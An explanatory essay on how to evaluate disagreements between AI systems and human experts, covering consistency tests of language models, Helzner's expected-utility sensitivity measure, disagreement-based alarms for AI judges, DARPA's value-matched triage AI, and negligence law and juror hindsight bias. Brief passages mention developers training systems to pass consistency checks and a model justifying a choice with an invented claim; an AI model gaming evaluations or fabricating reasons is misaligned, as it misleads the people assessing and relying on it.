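The models in those forecasting tests are now several generations old. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests whether seven recent models follow the law of total probability. In one item, three news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the model is shown how often each source has been right before. In separate conversations, it estimates the chance that the plant will close, the chance that a particular source is careful, and the chance of closure if that source is careful or if it is careless. The correct figures satisfy the law: 0.258 × 11.4% + 0.742 × 37.4% = 30.7%.

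GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers differed from the figures implied by its other answers by 1.5 percentage points on average, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 1.9. In log-odds, which give more weight to differences near 0% and 100%, Claude Haiku 5.5's average gap was more than four times GPT-6.1 Sol's.

Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from conflicting beliefs. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's gaps mostly appeared with some wordings and not others, so averaging several answers would reduce them. Gemini's conflicts tended to persist across wordings, so asking again would not remove them.

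For every model, direct answers that conflicted badly with its other answers had 2.2 to 4.8 times the error of those that fitted well, so a large gap was a useful warning. Some of this difference is unavoidable, because two figures that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth. But there was no general rule for which figure to believe. When Gemini's answers conflicted badly, the implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct one 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. So a reviewer who finds that the doctor's other answers imply 6.8% should not assume that this is more accurate than the doctor's direct answer of 3%.

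A system can pass one consistency check and fail another. According to *OptimismBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 never rated two events together as more likely than one of them alone, but it broke a rule about how probabilities should change with the size of a dose or cause in 29.2% of cases. Results also depend on how the tester extracts the probabilities. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its opposite differed from 100% by more than 10 points in 66.5% of pairs when the researchers read them from the likelihood of the model's first word, but in only 11.9% when the model wrote them out.

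### Expected utility as a test of choices

Choices can be inconsistent with each other, just as probabilities can. Suppose a doctor refers a patient with a 4% risk and sends home an otherwise similar patient with an 8% risk. Referring the first patient makes sense only if a missed case is at least 24 times as bad as a needless referral (0.96/0.04). Sending the second home makes sense only if it is at most 11.5 times as bad (0.92/0.08). No single ratio satisfies both conditions, so a reviewer can find the inconsistency without deciding how bad a missed case is. If the doctor had instead referred the 8% patient and sent the 4% patient home, any ratio between 11.5 and 24 would explain both choices.

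Expected-utility theory generalizes this test by replacing the loss with a utility, a number for how good each result is. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) presents the theory's axioms as tests for language models. A person must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C (transitivity). Mixing the same third option into both A and B, with the same probability, must not reverse the preference between them (independence). Preferences must also not jump suddenly (continuity). Anyone who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximizing the expected value of some utility.

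Someone whose preferences break transitivity, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, can lose money by paying a little for each swap and ending up with the original option. Recent models' choices are usually transitive on some subjects. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), a single ranking of outcomes correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of seven models' choices in comparisons not used to fit it. Results were less stable for moral dilemmas. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested models on 12 sets of dilemmas that differed in severity and in the order of the options, and no model's choices fitted a consistent ranking in all 12.

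### Helzner's measure of sensitivity

Few people or machines satisfy the axioms exactly, and some failures matter more than others. In *AI Decision Evaluation*, Helzner (2026) compares an insurance system that wavers between two nearly equal options with one that ignores unlikely but very costly claims. Calling both systems "inconsistent" would not distinguish between these failures.

Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) therefore measures how closely choices follow expected utility. It uses the *softmax* rule, which turns the expected utility V of each option into a probability of choosing it:

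P(choose option r) = exp(α × V(r)) / the sum of exp(α × V(j)) over every available option j.

α is the decision-maker's sensitivity. When α is zero, the decision-maker is equally likely to choose any option. As α approaches infinity, the probability of choosing the option with the highest expected utility approaches one. With two options, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the better one is α times the difference between their expected utilities.

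Helzner sets the worst possible result at 0 and the best at 1. On that scale, referring the clinic's patient with a 10% risk has an expected utility of 1 − 0.9/20 = 0.955, and sending the patient home has one of 1 − 2/20 = 0.900.

| Sensitivity α | Chance of choosing referral |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 20 | 75% |
| 60 | 96% |
| 100 | 99.6% |
| Infinite | 100% |

Helzner tried the measure on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024 and far behind current models. In one task, the models chose which of two to four insurance claims to send for investigation. In the other, they chose between gambles with prizes of up to $3, based on balls drawn from urns, some with unknown contents. Each model made about 300 choices per task at each of five *temperatures*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. Helzner then estimated how much α changed for each one-unit rise in temperature.

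| Model and task | Change in α | 90% interval | Probability that α falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance claims | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urn gambles | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance claims | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urn gambles | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 77% |

The study found an effect in two of the four combinations, both with GPT-4o. On the urn gambles, GPT-4o's α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to 52 at the highest. More random output should make choices less systematic, so this result mainly shows that the measure can detect an expected change.

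On the insurance task, the study could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more per unit of temperature, so it could easily have missed an effect on Claude as large as GPT-4o's. The results therefore do not show that temperature had no effect on Claude. Helzner also expressly rules out using them to rank the two models by rationality.

The largest limitation for judging a dispute is that α measures how well choices follow from beliefs and utilities that the method estimates from those same choices. The data barely distinguish the beliefs from the utilities. A system that wrongly believed every small claim was fraudulent, and always acted on that belief, could have a very high α. The experiment included no human experts, so it does not show how an experienced claims handler would have scored on the same tasks.

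### What disagreement alone proves

An evaluator can also check two parties' answers against each other. If an AI and a doctor differ on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, one of them is wrong on each of those 30. At least one of them therefore made 15 or more errors and is at most 85% accurate. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) develops this reasoning into a general method that requires no knowledge of the subject.

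The count does not show how many of the 30 errors the doctor made, which could be anywhere from none to all. The true total may also be higher, because any question that both got wrong adds two errors without adding a disagreement. Even if they agreed on all 100 questions, both could be wrong every time.

Corrada-Emmanuel's *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) uses such limits as an alarm. If a hospital requires 90% accuracy from both the AI and the doctor, 30 disagreements prove that at least one of them falls short. The alarm cannot go off falsely as long as every question has a correct answer, but it cannot show which one fell short.

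A small example from the first of these papers shows that the minimum number of errors implied by disagreement can be far below the actual number. GPT-4 and the researchers who built a test for AI judges each compared 25 pairs of chatbot answers, choosing the first, the second or a tie. The published table shows that they disagreed on 11 pairs, so at least one of them made six or more errors. Scored against a vote of human experts, the researchers made 11 errors and GPT-4 made 13. Five of the 14 verdicts on which they agreed were wrong by the same standard.

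Adding a second doctor narrows the possibilities, but only partly. Suppose the AI differs from each doctor on 30 of the 100 questions, and the doctors differ from each other on 10. The three then split on 35 questions, so they made at least 35 errors in total. On 25 of those questions, the AI disagrees with both doctors. Either the AI is wrong there or both doctors are, so if the AI made fewer than 10 errors, each doctor must have made more than 15. The answers alone don't show who is wrong, because a majority can be wrong. All three could have made exactly 15 errors, so the minimum for the least accurate of them is the same as it was with one doctor.

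Extra parties help more when a question has more than two possible answers. If three readers give three different diagnoses, at least two of them are wrong. If this happens with 30 patients, the three readers have made at least 60 errors in total, so at least one of them has made 20 or more.

### Testing the human expert in the same way

Human experts often fail these tests too. *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* reports that 78.1% of surveyed physicians gave a two-step sequence a higher chance of success than at least one of its steps, although a sequence cannot be more likely to succeed than any of its steps. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* reports that 91.9% of intelligence analysts gave competing explanations probabilities that did not add up to 100%. Their totals were off by about 15 percentage points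 on average.

Those studies used different questions from the AI tests, so the percentages do not show whether a doctor or an AI is more consistent. A fair comparison would give both the same questions, in the same form, and allow the same margin for small differences. A tester can put each question to an AI in a new conversation, but a doctor remembers earlier answers and can adjust later ones to match, so the tester would need to spread the doctor's questions over several days and mix them with others. The tester should also make the same number of attempts to find inconsistencies in each. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many large failures in Leela when they searched for difficult positions instead of choosing them at random, so a search aimed only at the AI would make the doctor look more consistent by comparison.

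Suppose the AI passes the consistency test and the doctor gives the four conflicting answers from the blood-test example. Until the doctor resolves the conflict, the 3% estimate can't justify sending the patient home, though the AI's 10% could still be wrong. If the doctor accepts 6.8%, both recommend referral, which ends the dispute. If the doctor instead lowers the 30% to 11% and can give a medical reason for it, the original dispute remains.

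Resolving conflicts between forecasts improves accuracy more when the method uses the reasoning behind them as well as the probabilities. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried several ways of repairing a GPT-5.1 forecaster's conflicting answers. Moving the probabilities to consistent values removed every measured conflict but improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. A second model, trained to read the forecaster's reasoning on all the related questions before revising its answers, improved the score by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the same approach improved it by 2.7%.

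Failing a consistency test on other patients is weaker evidence about the disputed one, but it is still relevant. *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* found that poker experts were both more consistent and more accurate than novices, and that within each level of expertise, more consistent people tended to be more accurate. If the AI and the doctor otherwise seem equally reliable, a clear difference in consistency is a reason to lean towards the more consistent one. A good record in past disagreements would be a stronger reason.

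### Consistent but wrong

A judge can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong, which is the main objection to these tests. In the clinic example, the AI's 10% and the doctor's 3% could each belong to a consistent set of answers. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found something similar in court decisions. Simple rules fitted to one judge's decisions were wrong about that judge only around 6% of the time, but did much worse at predicting other judges. When people disagree because each consistently applies a different rule, testing for consistency can't show whose rule is better.

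A judge can be consistent and still be useless. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note that answering 50% to every question passes three of their ten checks, including the one that requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 100%. A judge that gives the same answer each time a question is repeated can also be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studies errors in which a language model gives the same wrong answer in all 15 repeated attempts.

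Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the link varied greatly between checks. When they adjusted a model's answers to satisfy particular checks, the model improved on those checks but did not reliably become more accurate or do better on others. Anyone who uses a consistency test to choose between AI systems therefore has to keep the questions secret, or developers may train their systems to pass it.

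A failed consistency test shows that at least one answer in a set is wrong, but others may still be right. Passing the test doesn't make the answers correct, and Fluri and colleagues say their own checks can find errors but cannot prove that none remain. The chess engine Leela gave contradictory answers in thousands of positions and still played better than any human. An inconsistent AI can likewise be more accurate than a consistent doctor, so a reviewer who finds a contradiction should ask whether it changes the recommendation for the patient in question.

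## Decisions where the dispute is about values

An AI system and an expert can each be consistent, agree on every fact and probability, and still recommend different things because they weigh people or risks differently. In the clinic example, they would disagree about how bad a missed case is. Military triage, in which medics decide whom to treat first, provides harder examples.

### Six wounded soldiers

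*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray et al., 2024) introduces 62 triage scenarios written by cognitive scientists. In one, six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital where a medic has only an inexperienced colleague to help. If each treats three soldiers, the medic's patients will have a high chance of survival and the colleague's will have a low chance. If they treat all six together, everyone will have a moderate chance.

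The scenario gives no numbers, so suppose that "high" means 80%, "moderate" 50% and "low" 20%.

| Plan | Each soldier's chance | Average number of survivors | Chance that at most one survives | Chance that at least five survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide the soldiers | 80% for three, 20% for three | 3 | 6% | 6% |
| Treat all six together | 50% for everyone | 3 | 11% | 11% |

Hu and colleagues call dividing the soldiers the risk-averse choice, and on these numbers it does make very bad and very good results less likely. Someone who thinks every soldier deserves the same chance would treat them together. If an AI recommends dividing them but the medic treats them together, the survival of five soldiers doesn't show the medic was right. Even a thousand repetitions would only confirm the figures in the table, which both parties already accept.

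If "moderate" meant 30%, treating everyone together would save only 1.8 soldiers on average, and giving them equal chances would lead to more than one additional death. The AI and the medic should therefore check that they agree on the odds before concluding that their dispute is about values.

### The In the Moment program

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, announced a program on such decisions in March 2022. Its call for proposals, *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), defines difficult decisions as those where trusted decision-makers often disagree and no right answer exists. Because researchers can't score an AI against a right answer in these cases, DARPA proposed measuring how closely the AI's choices resemble those of people the military already trusts.

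The call describes two possible uses. An AI could help soldiers with little medical training to triage as a group of experienced medics would, or it could make triage decisions in the style of a particular hospital commander. In both cases, the AI would decide without a person approving each choice.

DARPA's *Developing Algorithms that Make Decisions Aligned with Human Experts* (2022) traces the idea to medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about the edge of an organ, so researchers accept an AI's outline if it falls within the range of outlines that experts draw. The comparison is imperfect because an organ has a real edge, even when nobody can see it clearly, whereas no examination of the six soldiers could reveal the right attitude to risk.

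### Measuring a medic's values

The program calls the traits that lead experts to decide differently "key decision-maker attributes". McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, studied four:

- **Merit focus** is how far someone prioritizes patients by their moral responsibility for the situation, for example by treating a victim before the attacker.
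- **Affiliation focus** is how far someone prioritizes patients who are closer to their own military unit.
- **Personal safety** is how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay** is how far someone prefers looking for more casualties to treating the ones already found.

Researchers measure these attributes with *probes*, short scenarios in which each choice reveals something about the person's priorities. A medic who treats the victim first in almost every probe has a high merit focus.

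In *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness*, Cohn, Bixler and colleagues (2025) studied two other attributes, the priority a person gives to saving the most lives and to patients' later quality of life. They estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario. They used fewer, and smoothed each person's answers into a probability distribution that shows both the average and how much the person's choices vary. When they used a single number instead, match scores stayed between about 0.3 and 0.5 out of 1, even for AI systems designed to match perfectly.

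### Setting the AI and scoring the match

Hu and colleagues set a language model's values by describing an attribute in its instructions. They asked for five answers under a description of someone high in the attribute and five under a description of someone low in it. To make the model act like a "high" person, they counted an option's appearances in the first five answers as votes for it and its appearances in the other five as votes against it. Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model, then chose the intended option 83% of the time for high settings and 86% for low ones, compared with about half the time without the descriptions.

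Kitware, one of the companies that built AI systems for the program, describes a later method in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a formula then selects the option whose rating is closest to the target. If two options have merit ratings of 0.9 and 0.3, the AI selects the first for a medic whose merit focus is 0.8 and the second for a medic whose merit focus is 0.4. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which tests this method, calls the option closest to the target "correct". By that definition, the correct answer can change when a different medic comes on duty, even if nothing about the patients has changed.

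Cohn and colleagues scored the match with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how different two probability distributions are. If P describes the medic's choices, Q the AI's and M the average of the two, it equals

½ × the sum of P × log₂(P/M) + ½ × the sum of Q × log₂(Q/M).

The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. As a simplified example, suppose a medic treats the victim first in 80% of probes. The divergence is 0 for an AI that also does so in 80% of probes, 0.07 if the AI does so in 50%, and 0.28 if it does so in 20%.

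The medic and the AI can make different decisions even when the score is perfect. If each treats the victim first in eight of ten probes, they could still disagree on four. The score describes a general tendency, so it is weak evidence about what the medic would have done for a particular patient.

The AI can also reach the intended choice for the wrong reason. When Hu and colleagues set Llama 2 to be risk-averse, it chose to divide the six soldiers. Its stated reason was that treating them together would probably lower the overall survival rate. This answer counts as a success under the scoring, although it rests on a claim invented by the model and absent from the scenario, rather than on caution about risk.

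### Whether medics trust an AI that matches them

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 US military medical personnel, mostly combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each person's attributes and then showed them decisions by several AI systems, including one that matched the person closely, one that matched poorly, and a baseline with no target to match. Participants rated how much they trusted each system.

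Closer matches received higher trust ratings, but the link was weak. The correlation was 0.22 when the AI matched one attribute and 0.23 when it matched several. Both were statistically significant, but at 0.22 the match accounts for only about 5% of the variation in trust. The link may usually be even weaker, because the study deliberately included very good and very poor matches, which tends to strengthen a correlation. DARPA's preliminary target for the program's second phase was 0.5, on a slightly different measure.

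When participants had to choose between the matched AI and the baseline, they chose the matched one 85% of the time, which equals DARPA's target. This is compatible with the weak correlation because a medic who has only a slight preference, or who trusts neither AI, still has to pick one. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target as the share of human decisions delegated to AI, but DARPA's call defines it as preference over a baseline algorithm. The result therefore doesn't mean that medics would delegate 85% of their decisions to the AI or prefer it to a human colleague.

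Earlier results were mixed. Cohn and colleagues found no significant link between match and trust among 32 participants. In their next study, they found a link for saving the most lives but not for quality of life. When they rescored that study with a new method, they found a link for both. The new method may well be better, but trying several methods on the same data makes a chance finding more likely. McVay and colleagues found a link with different attributes, which is useful support.

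McVay and colleagues also used virtual reality to test whether answers to probes predict behavior in a more realistic emergency, where participants could act more freely. They report that the measured attributes predicted, among other things, the order in which participants treated casualties, how they tagged them, and their evacuation decisions. This suggests that the probes measure something real, but the strength of the effects isn't reported, so it's unclear how well the probes would predict one medic's next decision. The test is also limited for the personal-safety attribute, because participants in virtual reality are not in danger.

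Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran trials with the same methods in October 2025. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, participants reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities did or did not match their own, and learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI. Dstl's account gives no results.

### What a match can establish

A good match shows that an AI tends to decide as a particular person would. Suppose two medics disagree about dividing the six soldiers and each has a perfectly matched AI. The two AI systems will recommend conflicting plans and both will get top scores, so the scores can't show which plan is right.

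Disagreements can help show whether an AI faithfully acts on a commander's values, which matters if the commander must answer for its decisions. When an AI given a profile of the commander's values disagrees with the commander, the AI may have different facts, the profile may be wrong, or the commander may have departed from their usual priorities. A reviewer can investigate each of these possibilities without deciding whose values are best.

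Trust is weaker evidence than a match. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024), who managed the program, defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions, and explains that the program focuses on human attributes rather than technical measures such as error rates. A medic could be very willing to delegate to an AI that makes the same mistakes as the medic. DARPA's *When should machines decide* describes the goal as AI that people are willing to trust "and not be foolish to do so", but the trust ratings and forced choices measure only the willingness.

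*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational decision to delegate must also consider the AI's accuracy and the actions available to it. Suppose one AI shares the medic's values exactly but misjudges patients' injuries in 12 of 100 cases. Another misjudges them in four cases and makes five other choices that conflict with the medic's values. If all these errors are equally bad, the medic should prefer the second AI, which makes nine errors rather than 12, even though its values match the medic's less closely.

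### Values a medic should not have

Some of the attributes that an AI is matched to may be faults. Hu and colleagues describe favouring members of one's own group as a lack of fairness, while McVay and colleagues treat affiliation focus as a setting for the AI to match. *DecisionFlow* (2025), which also tests AI on military triage, calls such settings "target biases". The First Geneva Convention of 1949 allows only urgent medical reasons to determine which wounded soldiers are treated first. An AI matched to a medic who treats comrades before more seriously injured enemies would copy the medic's violation, and the medic might trust the AI more for doing so.

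The program's defense is that it assumes competence and matches only the other attributes that shape decisions, an approach McVay and colleagues call "AI beyond competence". DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) says that attributes shape an expert's decisions "outside of their competence and expertise", and that the agency is not interested here in tasks with a clear right or wrong answer. On this view, a medic's values affect only the choice among acceptable options.

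This works well for the six soldiers if both plans save the same number on average. It works less well for affiliation focus, even when the injuries are comparable, as in Dstl's example. Someone has to be treated first, and treating a comrade first need not lead to any more deaths, but tossing a coin would be fairer.

The defense fails when values override medical need. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief, and the thief's injuries are more serious. The baseline AI treated the thief first. The same model, set to reward moral merit, treated the other person first. The setting made the more seriously injured patient wait, so it did more than break a tie. Expert disagreement about such a case would not prove that both choices are acceptable, because some experts may be prejudiced or mistaken.

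Someone therefore has to check the options before matching anyone's values. In *Role-Based Ethics for Decision-Maker Alignment*, Rauch, Molineaux and colleagues (2025) propose comparing an AI's triage decisions with professional guidelines and allowing departures that similar past decisions justify. A hospital could use this check to remove unacceptable options, then let the medic's values decide among the rest. Cohn and colleagues also want official doctrine to limit personalization, and warn that matching a strong preference for quality of life could give patients with severe disabilities lower priority. However, past decisions are a risky standard because a unit that has long favoured its own members will have many precedents for doing so.

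A medic may also reject a value that shows up in their own choices. *Position* (2026) describes an AI that reasons as a person would want to given enough time and information, which may differ from how the person decides under pressure. Suppose a medic is ashamed to see their affiliation score. An AI that ignores unit membership would disagree with some of the medic's past choices but follow the values the medic endorses.

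## How courts and jurors judge a disagreement with AI

When a patient sues a doctor who rejected an AI system's advice, the court needs a standard that doesn't depend on the jurors' own values. In most such cases that standard is negligence. The court asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonably competent doctor would have, given what a doctor could have known at the time. But the people who apply this standard nearly always know that the patient came to harm.

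### The test for negligence

A patient has to prove that the doctor owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm. Disputes about AI advice are mostly about breach, which means that the doctor's conduct fell below the *standard of care*, the level of care the law requires. According to *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, jurors are supposed to put themselves in the defendant's position at the time and judge the conduct, not its outcome.

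In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, which *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) describes as the standard account of reasonable care. Omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of injury (P) times the size of the injury (L). In the clinic example, referral has a burden of 1 and a missed case a loss of 20. At the AI's estimate of 10%, P × L is 2, so sending the patient home is negligent. At the doctor's estimate of 3%, P × L is 0.6, so sending the patient home is reasonable. The formula puts the threshold at 5% instead of 4.8% because it counts the burden of referral for every patient, including those who turn out to be ill.

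The formula doesn't specify whose probability to use, but a court would want the one a competent doctor would have reached with the information available. If the AI's 10% was on the doctor's screen, it was part of that information, and the doctor needs a reason for staying at 3%, such as the reassuring sign. If the hospital bought the system a year later, the AI's estimate doesn't show that the doctor was careless, even if it was accurate.

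*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* explains that English courts rely more on professional opinion. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy, which the doctor gave without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors disagreed about those precautions, and the court found no negligence because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted the practice. Since *Bolitho* (1997), that opinion must also have a logical basis. In *Marriott* (1999), the court found a doctor's failure to refer a patient indefensible even though the chance of serious harm was small.

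Under the *Bolam* test, two doctors can make opposite decisions about the same patient without either being negligent. If a doctor rejects an AI's advice, is sued for negligence and wins, the court has found the decision acceptable without finding that the doctor was right and the AI wrong.

### Why directors get more protection than doctors

American courts are more lenient with company directors. Under the *business judgment rule*, a court presumes that directors acted properly if they informed themselves, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision. The court does not ask whether a reasonable director would have made the same decision, unless the decision was irrational.

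Suppose a board studies an AI forecast that a new factory will lose money, hears its managers' reasons for optimism and builds the factory anyway. If the factory fails, the business judgment rule protects the directors, even if most boards would have followed the forecast. A doctor who considers an AI's advice just as carefully and rejects it can still lose in court if no competent doctor would have made the same choice.

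A good result doesn't protect directors who failed to inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union agreed to sell the company for well above its market price. Delaware's Supreme Court still found them grossly negligent, because they had approved the sale at a two-hour meeting without properly examining what the company was worth.

One common justification for the rule is that investors can spread their money over many companies, so they want directors to take worthwhile risks. Patients can't spread their risks this way. Another justification, which applies just as much to doctors, is that judges reviewing a failed venture may think the failure was obvious all along, and fear of this would make directors too timid.

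### The same decision before and after a flood

Kamin and Rachlinski tested how well people apply the negligence standard when they know the outcome. They had 76 Stanford students listen to half an hour of testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice or debris could collect under the bridge in winter and flood the land upstream. An operator who could raise the bridge would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage. Under Hand's formula, the city should hire the operator if the yearly chance of a preventable flood is above 10%.

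Some students heard the testimony as members of a planning committee, before any flood, and 6 of the 25 (24%) voted to hire the operator. Others heard nearly identical testimony as jurors, after the city had decided not to hire the operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. The judge told them to use only the information available when the city made its decision, but 15 of the 26 (58%) held the city liable.

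A third group also heard the judge warn about hindsight and ask them to think of other ways events might have turned out. This made almost no difference, with 14 of 25 (56%) finding the city liable. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in studies where considering alternatives had worked, participants had to state them, not just think about them.

The students' probability estimates changed less than their verdicts. The mean estimate, inferred from the published averages, was about 9% before the flood and 13% after it. Those figures are on either side of the 10% threshold, so a modest change in the estimate was enough to reverse many decisions.

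Some of that change may have been reasonable. Hedden argues that an outcome can be evidence of what the earlier facts supported, and a flood in the bridge's first winter suggests that the risk was higher than it looked. By the rule used earlier for the chest-pain case, a rise from 9% to 13% would be rational for someone whose uncertainty about the right figure had a standard deviation of about 6 points. Even so, the city made the choice that three quarters of people would have made in advance, and most of the people who judged it afterwards ruled against it. The experiment was small, though, and its student jurors decided alone, without the discussion or burden-of-proof instructions that a real jury would have.

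### When the AI saw what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied disagreement with AI directly in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Xi and Shroff (2025) report in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* that 1,334 American adults each read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The participants then answered one question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care to the patient. A "no" meant siding with the patient or their family.

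The radiologist made the same mistake in every version of a case, but the AI's part in it varied. The table uses the figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read about the AI | Found the radiologist at fault, brain bleed | Found the radiologist at fault, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
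| AI missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Contradicting a correct AI made the radiologist look worse than having no AI, by 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* quotes Bernstein calling this an "AI penalty". He suspects people think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

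Participants had some reason to judge the radiologist more harshly when the AI had found the bleed. The radiologist had the AI's warning at the time, and the warning suggests that the bleed was visible enough to find. By the same reasoning, a miss by the AI should have counted in the radiologist's favour, but it made no clear difference until participants learned how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no bleed.

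A real trial might increase the penalty. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once someone has pointed out an abnormality on an image, jurors can see it and find it hard to excuse an expert who missed it. An AI's mark on the scan could have the same effect. But real jurors also hear expert witnesses and far more detail than these participants did, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often radiologists would lose in court.

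### What a flag is worth when half of flags are false

An AI's *false discovery rate* is the share of its flags that are false. A hospital can know this rate before it scans the patient, so it belongs in an ex ante judgment. A juror who knows the outcome knows that this flag was correct, but the radiologist knew only that half of the AI's flags were false.

On its own, such a flag means a 50% chance of a bleed. That is a strong reason to look carefully, especially if the patient is about to receive a drug that makes bleeding worse. But the radiologist looked and saw nothing, so the relevant figure is the chance of a bleed when the AI has flagged the scan and a competent radiologist has cleared it.

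In *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, the radiologists missed 12 intracranial hemorrhages (ICH, bleeding inside the skull), all of which the AI had detected. By a rough estimate from the published detection rates, they missed about 1.1% of the bleeds that the AI caught. The AI also flagged 12.65% of the scans without a bleed. At that rate, half of its flags would be false in a hospital where about 12% of the patients scanned had a bleed, so the 50% in the jury experiment is realistic.

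Of 100 flags, then, 50 are real bleeds, and the radiologists miss about 0.57 of them. They clear nearly all of the 50 false flags. The chance of a bleed after a radiologist overrules a flag is therefore about 0.57/50.5, or 1.1%. The next table repeats the calculation for other false discovery rates.

| Share of flags that are false | Chance of a bleed after a flag | Chance of a bleed if the radiologist then clears the scan |
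|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 18% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 0.1% |

A juror who assumes that the AI is almost always right will think the radiologist ignored an 18% risk. At the disclosed rate, the risk was about 1%. Radiologists who overrule such flags are therefore wrong about once in 100 times, and lawsuits come from those cases.

The risk also depends on who is reading the scan. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, the residents (doctors in training) missed 12 bleeds. The AI flagged six of them, but it also flagged 101 scans without a bleed. If the residents correctly cleared all 101, then 6 of the 107 flagged scans they cleared (5.6%) had a bleed.

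Even a 1% risk may justify another precaution, such as asking a colleague to check the scan. Under Hand's formula, the check is worthwhile if its burden is less than about 1% of the harm from a missed bleed, assuming the colleague would find the bleed. For a suspected stroke, that burden includes delay, because clot-dissolving drugs work best when given early. The false discovery rate therefore helps to show what was reasonable, but it is not enough on its own.

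It is unclear whether the participants reasoned this way. The same 50% rate lowered the share who found fault by 24 percentage points for the bleed but by less than 6 for the cancer, and with about 136 people in each group, chance could easily produce the smaller drop. Bernstein and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation, that reminding people of the AI's errors makes them more forgiving of the radiologist's.

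### One reading or two

In their next experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, the researchers varied how the radiologist had worked but kept the error and the harm the same. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case, in which a 50-year-old patient arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The AI correctly flags the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reports no bleed. The patient then receives a clot-dissolving drug that worsens the bleeding and causes irreversible brain damage.

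In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without the AI, then again after seeing the flag, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Of the 142 people who read the first version, 106 (about 75%) found that the radiologist had failed in the duty of care. Of the 140 who read the second, 74 (53%) did. The difference of 22 points has a margin of error of about 11 points.

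The effect is consistent with the legal test, since the second reading was extra care that the radiologist took before anyone knew the outcome. It also resembles the business judgment rule, in that a better process protected someone whose decision turned out badly. But the radiologist who read twice had also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's, so the experiment can't show whether the extra reading, the earlier opinion or both mattered to the participants.

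A radiologist who reads the same scan twice is likely to make some of the same errors both times, so the second reading might reduce liability more than it reduces missed bleeds. The second reading also takes time, and in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between reading time and legal risk that each practice has to resolve for itself.

### The incentive to follow the AI

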